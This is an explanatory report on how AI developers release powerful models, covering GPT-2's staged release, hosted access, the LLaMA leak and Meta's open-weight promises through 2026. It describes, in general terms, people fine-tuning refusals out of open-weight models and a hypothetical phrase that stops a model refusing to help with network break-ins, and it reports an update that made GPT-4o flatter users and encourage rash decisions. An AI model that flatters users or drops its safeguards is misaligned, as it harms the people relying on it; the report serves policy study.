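# Responsible release of powerful AI models: what companies have promised, how they decide, and what they have done

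## What is released when a company opens a model?

Responsible release means deciding who may use a new AI model, in what form and after which checks, considering the harm people could do with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them, while Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai have put models on the internet for anyone to copy. When Mark Zuckerberg promised in January 2024 that Meta would "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly", neither "open source" nor "responsibly" had an agreed meaning in AI. A year earlier, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found no common standard for responsible release and no body in a position to set one.

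### The parts of a model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set by training. The developer collects a vast body of text and other material (the training data) and runs a set of programs (the training code) that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the material well. A much shorter program, the inference code, then uses the weights to compute a reply to whatever a user types. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed. The weights produced at that cost are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy.

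Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. Developers use similar methods to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is one kind of safeguard. Other safeguards are separate from the model. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can filter requests and replies, use software to look for patterns of abuse, and set rules about who may hold an account.

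A user of a hosted model sends a request and gets a reply, while a person who holds the weights runs the model on their own machines. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the holder can leave out the filters because they are separate programs. The refusals are in the weights, but the holder can fine-tune them away or train in abilities that the developer tried to keep out. Hosted users can also get around refusals, for example through prompting, and some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service. But the host can monitor all of this and stop it.

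People often remove refusals from open models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The tags don't measure harm, since many people simply dislike refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the consultancy Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, a company that publishes weights. The framework adds that running and altering the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise, which keeps most people from doing it themselves. But one capable person can alter a model and upload it for everyone else.

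### The range of access

Release is a matter of degree. AI researchers were already discussing many release options when Solaiman arranged them on a gradient from fully closed to fully open and placed the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 on it. As access widens, outsiders can study a model better, but its developer has less control over the risks. Later writers have divided the gradient in different ways, and the table below uses six steps.

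| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can correct or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or at most published results | All use | Everything |
| Selected access | Use of the hosted model, for approved users | Requests from each approved user | The model, its filters and any user's access |
| General hosted access | Use through an app or a programming interface (API), for anyone who signs up | Requests from each account | The model, its filters and any account; the whole service if need be |
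| Weights under a restrictive licence | A copy of the weights, with conditions on use | Download counts and whatever users choose to make public | Future versions only, plus legal action over breaches that come to light |
| Weights under a permissive licence | A copy of the weights, with few conditions | The same | Future versions only |
| Full publication | Weights, training data and training code | The same | Future versions only, and others can now rebuild the model |

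The big change in a developer's control comes between the third row and the fourth, where Zhang (2026) draws a red line in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. On the closed side of the line, a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model or shut it down, but it can do none of this to copies that people have taken of a model on the other side.

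Selected access has recently become important for the most capable models. Zhang gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Developers can also select who receives weights, for instance by sending them only to approved researchers. Solaiman considers this barrier useful but unreliable, because a recipient can pass the file on. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. This kind of plan, which widens access in steps with time between them to look for problems, is called staged release.

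A restrictive licence is hard to enforce. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, so it rarely learns of a breach, and going to court is slow and costly. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations of Chinese military use as a sign of how weak such terms are. Licences presumably work best on businesses with a reputation and assets to lose, which are seldom the users people worry about.

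Developers choose separately how much to publish and which uses to permit, so the six steps don't form a strict order. BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers, published the weights, data and code of its language model BLOOM, but the model's licence prohibits certain uses.

### Why publication is final

A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. OpenAI first ran its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service, added an API seven months later, and could in principle have then published the weights. Tse and colleagues call releases of weights "one-directional" and treat this as one of the defining features of the subject.

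The asymmetry gives a developer who is unsure about a model a reason to wait, since waiting keeps both choices open. The strength of that reason depends on what the developer expects to learn in the meantime. Delay also deprives researchers and small firms of weights they would have used. The decision affects people outside the company and its home country too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)*, a statement of research priorities, describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders once the weights are released.

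Suppose a company releases a model, and a month later an outside researcher discovers that an odd turn of phrase stops it from refusing requests, so that it will help anyone break into a computer network.

If the model runs only on the company's servers, engineers can block the phrase that afternoon with a filter. They can also search any records they have kept for accounts that used the phrase, and suspend those accounts. Then they can retrain the model or bring back an older one. All users get the repair with their next request, though it doesn't undo any break-ins that took place in March.

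OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, with a different kind of flaw. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users, feed their anger and encourage rash decisions. The company finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could fix the model quickly because it hosted it, but hosting had not helped it catch the problem before launch. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the test scores looked good and trial users liked it.

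Now suppose that the company had published the weights on 1 March. It can release a repaired version and ask Hugging Face to remove the old one, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers. But everyone who downloaded the model in March still has the flawed copy, some of them have built products on it, and none of them has to install the repair. The company doesn't know who most of these people are. A public warning would let honest users protect themselves, but it would also tell everyone with an old copy what the phrase can do.

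People can copy an open model within hours of its release. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it the same day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had copied it and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A Microsoft employee explained that a board had to approve every model before publication, in a report carried by Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). Microsoft removed the model over a missed test rather than a known danger, so the episode is evidence about how fast copies spread but provides little evidence about harm.

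Some users want this permanence. A firm that has built its business on a downloaded model need not worry that the developer will change the model, raise its price or switch it off.

### Open weights and open source

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. In software the term promises more. Anyone may use an open source program for any purpose, study it, change it and share it, and the programmer supplies the source code so that people really can. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition for software, carried these four freedoms over to AI in October 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. To qualify, a developer has to provide three things:

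- the weights and other learned parameters, on terms that the initiative approves;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system;
- "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The same requirements apply if a developer advertises "open source weights". Few well-known models meet them. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. It adds that these results are not certifications. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence.

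The third item is the disputed one, because it lets a developer describe some of the training data without releasing it. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that the training data is the source code of a neural network, and that a definition that leaves it out makes no sense. The initiative replies that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily need the original data, and that a stricter rule would shut open source AI out of fields like medicine, where the law forbids sharing records. People can fine-tune a model without the original data, but they often need it to learn why the model behaves as it does or to rebuild it differently.

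The definition of open source has no safety requirement, so a dangerous model can fully meet it. Users must be free to use the model for any purpose, so a licence that bans weapons work disqualifies it. A developer that attaches ethical conditions to its weights, as BigScience did, therefore gives up the open-source label.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 group of large economies approved a document on shared language for AI openness, in which they conceded that the meaning of both terms remains contested (G7, 2026). According to the Open Source Initiative's announcement, a model under a proprietary licence should be labelled "weights available", and only one under an open source licence should be labelled "open weights". In common usage, a model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence.

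### Benefits and harms

The first argument for releasing a model's weights is that outside researchers can check the developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Some research is hardly possible without the weights, including much of the work on how models compute their answers. Open weights also help with privacy, because a clinic or law firm can run a downloaded model on its own premises without sending its files to anyone else.

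Open models are also often much cheaper than closed ones and reach about 90% of their performance at launch, according to the OECD, as reported by Digital Watch in *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. Someone still has to pay to make them, though, and open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). Solaiman gives particular weight to the spread of power, because if only a few rich companies can build and study these systems, those companies also decide whose languages, values and needs the systems serve.

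Misuse is the harm critics raise most often, and some of it has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. For feared harms such as help with biological weapons, much of the argument is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. Misuse is also harder to trace once a model is published, because the developer cannot see abuse or connect it to a culprit, and users can remove any hidden marks meant to identify text and pictures as the work of AI.

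A model's flaws spread along with its weights. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of the site's downloads. A bias or security hole in one of them can appear in thousands of products at once, and the maker of each product has to notice any fix and install it.

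## What did the first staged and restricted releases achieve?

Until 2019, AI researchers usually published the models they trained. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a subject the user chose, but declined to publish the full version. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abusive posts in bulk. The model was crude by the standards of a few years later. Users usually needed a few tries to get a good passage, and the model sometimes made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

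OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, instead of the full model with 1.5 billion. It also withheld the training data and training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model themselves, but expected the delay to keep the number of such groups small at first and to give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

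### GPT-2 in four steps

Three months later, in May 2019, OpenAI began to publish the remaining sizes in steps, starting with the second, and called this approach staged release. To decide when to release each size, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from it, how much human effort that took, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It set no single test that a model had to pass, so the decision was a matter of judgement.

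| Parameters | Published | How often readers found hand-picked stories credible | Average credibility of unselected stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | – | – |
| 355 million | May 2019 | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | about 75% | 6.91 |

The credibility figures come from two studies by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the whole process, describes both. In the first study, the researchers gave each model the opening of a New York Times article, generated 20 continuations and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the stories from the two larger models about as credible as real Times articles.

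The second study did not pick the best stories by hand, because someone producing propaganda in bulk would not have time to do so. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The difference in ratings between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story.

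OpenAI cited the small gap in persuasiveness between the two largest models as a reason to publish the largest. This comparison was sensible once the 774-million version was public. In general, though, if the steps between models are small enough, each model will be only slightly more persuasive than the last, and the developer may never ask whether the total increase is acceptable. The scores are also narrow evidence, since every story in the second study began from the same report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship.

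### Partners, detectors and forums

OpenAI let Cornell and three other research institutions study the larger GPT-2 models before publication. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect the model's text. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. The fine-tuned models soon picked up the vocabulary and themes of each ideology, though they occasionally argued for the other side. This was early evidence that testing a model as published is not enough, because other people can train it further.

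The partners' contract required them to report to OpenAI every four weeks and to submit each manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. A company that controls access in this way may not hear about every problem its partners find. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors could share unflattering results without fear of losing that access.

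Machine-written text turned out to be hard to detect. A simple statistical detector was right 88% of the time about text from the smallest model but only 74% of the time about text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI then built a stronger detector that reached about 95% on the largest model, but it had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. If a social network checked a million posts written by people, and the detector was wrong about 5% of them, it would flag 50,000 as machine-written. The stronger detector also needed about 70 words to pass 90% accuracy, and many posts are shorter.

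OpenAI's staff also monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment campaigns. They saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found no one writing the software to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the early interest to press coverage of the model. OpenAI's own warning had produced much of that coverage, so its release strategy may have encouraged some of the interest in misuse.

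OpenAI learned a good deal about readers, detectors and early users during these months, but it could not show that the delay had prevented any harm, because there was no comparison case in which it published everything in February. Seeing little misuse could mean that the delay worked, that the model was too weak to be worth misusing, or that the people misusing it kept quiet. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing, and concluded that staging mainly affects people with less skill and money.

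### The students who copied it

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. That month, three months before OpenAI published its largest model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released a reproduction of the same size. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes them as master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and, like OpenAI, collected their training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Google supplied the computing, which they estimated cost about $50,000. On most tests their model predicted text about as well as the original.

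The students gave two arguments for publishing. The first was that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to copy, and they had just shown that it wasn't. The second was that language models are the best tools for detecting text written by language models, so withholding them hurts defenders. The second argument looks weaker, because when OpenAI built its detector, it got better results from RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, than from a version of GPT-2 with the same capacity. Defenders did need samples of GPT-2's writing to train detectors, but OpenAI had published a large set of those in May.

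Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also trained a copy and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In his *Addendum* he accepted that his model would have had less effect than the original, but he thought it would still have some and that publishing it would undermine his message. OpenAI could persuade one student to wait, but it would have had to persuade every capable group to maintain the delay, because one release was enough to end it.

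The dataset that Gokaslan and Cohen built for their copy was still being downloaded almost 500,000 times a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). By November 2019 other developers had published models larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" could no longer work for a model whose design and smaller versions were already public.

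### Was it publicity?

Many academics had suspected a stunt from the start. According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, the reaction among language researchers was largely negative, and they saw nothing special in the model and no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. In a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing science. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, although The Next Web called this a normal way to announce research.

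A critique carried by Zeus News made the more substantial point that withholding a model achieves something only if others can't soon build it. It predicted that one of dozens of laboratories would produce similar work within a month or two. It was right that others would build such a model, but too early, as the Brown students' copy came out after six months. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that developers have to get used to considering how people might misuse what they publish.

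By August some critics had taken a middle view. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, judged that staging had done little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended it on similar grounds, saying that the field would need examples of how to handle dangerous research and that somebody had to create the first one. OpenAI's motives are probably impossible to settle, since a company can be sincerely worried and also want publicity. It is easier to check whether other developers took similar steps. GROVER's developers also released their model in stages and gave researchers early access, and Salesforce published an analysis of social effects along with its own language model.

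### GPT-3 and the case for hosting

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers instead of releasing it in stages. GPT-3, which it introduced in June 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Customers had to apply for access to the model's API. OpenAI argued that keeping the model behind an API made it easier to respond to misuse, and that income from the service would pay for its research.

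A year earlier the company had seen such a service mainly as a danger. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that someone might eventually build a public API for producing text in bulk, which would let unskilled people do harm they otherwise couldn't. An API does lower the skill needed for misuse, but a developer that runs the API itself can also see requests and refuse them.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into a general argument. Shevlane pointed out that AI software is also a tool, which people can use without owning. Researchers had tended to think of it as information, to be either shared or withheld. If users don't own the software, the developer can try to block a model's dangerous abilities while leaving the safe ones available. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what users do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse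 engineering the system. It is hard to prevent this when the software runs on the user's own machine, so Shevlane favours cloud services.

Structured access lets the developer keep allowing some uses and blocking others for as long as it hosts the model. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, by contrast, ended with everyone getting the whole model, including its harmful uses. The argument for structured access depends on how well the developer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is often difficult. For example, a fraudster and a charity may both ask for a moving letter about a sick child. Structured access also leaves the company to decide what outsiders may study. Shevlane thought both the interfaces and the institutions around them could be much improved.

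Hosting did not solve the problem of replication either. In July 2022 BigScience published BLOOM, an open model with about as many parameters as GPT-3. But this had taken two years and a huge collaboration, whereas two students had matched GPT-2 in six months.

### LLaMA escapes

Meta tried an approach between hosting a model and publishing its weights. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, which beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it wanted to let researchers without huge computers study such models. It sent the weights to people it had approved case by case in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. They had to accept a licence that allowed only noncommercial research, which Meta said would help to "prevent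 misuse".

On 3 March somebody posted a link to the LLaMA files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. By then, the approval process had been in place for a week. LLaMA was the most powerful model of its kind yet available for public download, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests alleging copyright infringement. At least one copy on GitHub went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. But the original link used BitTorrent, in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single host could delete the files.

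Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) noted that advocates of open research hoped the leak would push developers to build safeguards, while most of the large companies kept their models closed.

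In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of a US Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak regrettable but predictable (US Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread, yet appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of that risk. They also complained that LLaMA had few safeguards. It wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

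The senators had a stronger case on foresight than on harm. As examples of what people had done with LLaMA, they cited automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers took down after it gave false and troubling answers. They conceded that criminals had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and fraud. They also acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. Their argument for hosting was only that a central operator can respond to abuse after it starts.

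They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whether it had considered offering an API instead, and whether it had guidelines on when a model should stay private. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Some advocates of open-source AI saw the letter as a threat.

### From restricted weights to restricted uses

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. The company no longer chose researchers one by one and put more work into safety instead. Its developers attacked the models to look for dangerous behaviour, and they published a guide to responsible use and a policy that forbade crime, deception and spam, according to Engadget's *Meta and Microsoft release Llama 2, an AI language model*. Demand may have mattered as much as the leak in Meta's decision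 to open up. More than 100,000 people had asked for the first LLaMA, according to IT-Online (2023), and the senators quoted Meta's chief AI scientist as saying that open models were key to the company's commercial success.

The year before, BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion had both come with licences that let people download the model but prohibited a list of uses, including harassment and the exploitation of children. Anyone who distributed a modified version had to impose the same prohibitions. Meta kept similar conditions in its later Llama licences.

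These terms were as hard to enforce as other conditions on published weights. The takedown requests for LLaMA suggest that large websites will remove files when a rights holder complains. But the senators noted that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic images of real people, despite its licence. The law was also unclear, because no court had yet decided whether copyright protects a model's weights.

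### What later policies had to plan for

A developer can delay a capability only until a competitor reproduces and publishes it, which took about six months for GPT-2. So a company that plans a staged release has to estimate when someone else will publish an equivalent model, and what it can learn or fix before then. OpenAI had listed the likelihood of replication among its considerations by May 2019. Delay is also effective for longer when a model costs millions of dollars to train than when it costs $50,000.

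Sharing model weights with more people also raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them, accidentally or deliberately. The chance of at least one leak is about 0.4% with four recipients and 63% with a thousand, and one leak is enough to make the weights available to everyone. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out this trade-off in 2019, when OpenAI had only four partner institutions, while Meta later invited applications from researchers around the world.

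A developer should therefore run its tests for public release before it sends weights to a large group of outsiders, because it may not get another chance. A developer that wants time to watch how people use a model can host it first without sharing the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time in 2026. A developer that hosts a model still has to guard the weights, since Stability AI's Stable Diffusion leaked during its hosted stage.

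## What has Meta promised and released since 2024?

At the start of 2024, anyone could download Llama 2, and Meta was training its successor. On 18 January, Mark Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta would bring its two AI research groups closer together and aim for general intelligence, a single AI system that can do most of the mental work people can. According to VentureBeat, he wrote in the caption that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available".

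Beebom's *Meta is Working to Achieve AGI* quoted him as saying that Meta would "generally want to lean towards open source" for as long as this made sense and was "the safe and responsible thing to do". The first condition would let Meta keep a model closed for business reasons, even if publishing it was safe. He preferred openness because valuable technology tends to end up controlled by a few, and he thought that publishing it would spread the benefits.

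Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, thought the announcement was also an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and recruit researchers, many of whom were choosing OpenAI or well-funded start-ups. Meta's former head of AI had dismissed general intelligence as "technobabble". Zuckerberg told The Verge that he now talked about it partly because the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems.

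### When would Meta stop?

In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Podcast), Zuckerberg explained what might make Meta stop publishing models. Meta was about to release two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and was still training one with 405 billion. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," he said. Meta would keep a model closed if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt it was "not responsible" to open it.

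When Patel asked what sort of change he had in mind, Zuckerberg said the question was which harms Meta would be unable to mitigate, without naming an ability. He compared this to running a social network, where Meta had identified 18 or 19 categories of harmful behaviour and built AI systems to detect them.

Patel objected that this doesn't work for published weights, because people can fine-tune the safeguards away. He imagined a future model that could explain from a picture of a Petri dish why someone's smallpox sample had failed to grow. Zuckerberg agreed that, although most people would use the model as it came, some with bad intentions would try to strip out its protections. He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training, but accepted that a capable enough attacker could still be a risk if nobody had AI to counter them. He worried more about an untrustworthy government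 or company having much stronger AI than everyone else.

His test therefore depends on what counts as mitigation, and it is much stricter if only protections that still work after a model is published count. Zuckerberg did not say which he meant. Patel wished Meta would write down what would make it withhold a model, as other companies had done. Zuckerberg called this a fair point but said Meta was focusing on harms that were already happening, such as fraud and violence. Meta published risk thresholds the following year.

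Patel also asked whether Meta would publish a $10 billion model if testers who were able to fine-tune it found it totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said.

Zuckerberg thought that releasing models openly could save Meta money and keep it from depending on another company's model. Meta had earlier published its designs for servers and data centres. The industry adopted them, suppliers made the parts in larger volumes, and he said the lower prices saved Meta billions of dollars. Meta now expected to spend tens of billions or more on AI, so it could save billions if outsiders found a way to run its models 10% more cheaply. Apple had stopped Meta from launching features on iPhones, and he feared that a handful of companies with closed models would have the same power over anyone who built on them.

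These benefits come from treating a model as infrastructure. Meta does not publish the code of Instagram, which is a product. Zuckerberg said that if the model became "more of the product itself", publishing it would be a "trickier economic calculation", because Meta would then be turning its own product into a commodity. He didn't think this had happened yet.

### The essay of July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, almost six times the size of the largest Llama 2. By then Llama had mostly caught up with closed models, according to Fortune (2024), and the largest version matched or beat them on several tests.

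Zuckerberg's essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published the same day, was less guarded than the interview. In the passages Fortune (2025) quoted, he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and said it would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies".

His safety argument dealt separately with accidents and deliberate misuse. He expected fewer accidents with open models because many more people can examine them. To judge misuse, he proposed asking whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with information from a quick web search. This test of marginal risk gets easier to pass as more information becomes available elsewhere. He thought governments and large institutions could hold off small groups of criminals by running similar models on far more computers. He argued that keeping weights secret would not stop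 hostile states, since their spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

Zuckerberg's business argument was that publishing models would not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not rely on selling access to them. He added that the field was so competitive that releasing any one model would not give away much of a lead. He again cited Apple's control over its phones as a major reason for wanting open models. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*, he thought Llama could become the industry standard only if Meta kept it open "generation after generation", and he expected the next year's models to be among the industry's best.

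### What the Llama licence allowed

Zuckerberg called Llama open source throughout this period, but its licence had conditions. The best known applied to companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released a model. They needed separate permission to use the model, which Meta could refuse. A company that passed 700 million after the release did not need this permission.

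Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta wasn't trying to keep these companies from using Llama. He said it wanted a share of the revenue if a firm like Microsoft or Amazon was going to resell the model from its cloud, and that it had reached deals with basically all the major cloud providers for Llama 2. But the clause applied to any company with enough users, whatever it wanted the model for, including a rival social network that wanted to run Llama inside its own app.

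Developers who built on Llama 3.1 also had to display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they made from it and distributed. Later in 2024, Meta released its first Llama models that could interpret images, but did not license them to people or companies based in the European Union.

A separate acceptable use policy prohibited uses including violence, fraud and the exploitation of children, as well as some activities that are legal in many countries, such as military work, espionage and operating critical infrastructure.

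In November 2024 Meta made an exception to its ban on military use, allowing American defence and national security agencies to use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that it was in America's interest for American open models to become the world standard. A few days earlier Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said this use was unauthorised.

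The Open Source Initiative had objected to the "open source" label in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. It noted that the licence limited commercial use for some companies and that the use policy banned certain purposes for everyone, whereas an open source licence may not discriminate against users or fields of work. The organisation did not write its definition for AI until more than a year later, so its objection rested on the ordinary rules for software, not on training data. Meta could have met the objection by changing the licence, without publishing anything more.

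### From Llama 4 to a closed model

The next generation, Llama 4, was less successful than Zuckerberg had predicted. In April 2025 Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it did not publish. Users were lukewarm about Llama, and it did only moderately well in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In summer 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work into a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang.

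On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, about giving everyone an AI assistant more capable than any human. He still wanted to share the benefits "as broadly as possible", but he warned that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't say what the concerns were or which models they applied to.

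The letter gave only a safety reason. On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg added practical and competitive ones. He said some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether sharing those models would mainly help competitors. He also said Meta's thinking had not changed much, since it had always published some models and withheld others.

Meta released Muse Spark, the new group's first model, on 8 April 2026 and kept it closed. People could use it free through Meta's website and app. Meta also offered an API, at first only to selected partners, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta did not disclose the model's size, design, training data or training methods, so outsiders learned much less about it than they had about Llama. Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, a combined score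 from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Zuckerberg wrote on the day of the launch that the Muse family would include new open source models, but he gave no date. In 2024 he had argued that Meta could afford to publish its models because selling access to them was not its business. By the time of the launch, Meta was entering that business with the API.

### The letter of August 2026

In Meta's letter *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that Meta Superintelligence Labs were "up and running". He thus presented the closed period as a pause while the new group got started. By saying "some", he kept the freedom he had claimed in April 2024 to withhold particular models.

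Most of his reasons were about safety. He argued that widely used open software has proved more secure because more people find and fix its flaws, and said Hugging Face had recently used open models to fix weaknesses during a security incident. He thought the most dangerous course would be for leading AI companies to build powerful models and keep them to themselves, even if they justified this "in terms of responsibility and safety". The argument rests on his view that a balance of power protects people better than restrictions do.

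He was less certain about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that there are few historical precedents, and that bad actors have rarely made harmful compounds although they have been able to for decades. He said companies should keep working to reduce the risk in their models, and that if harmful examples began to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". Such a change would come too late for weights that were already public.

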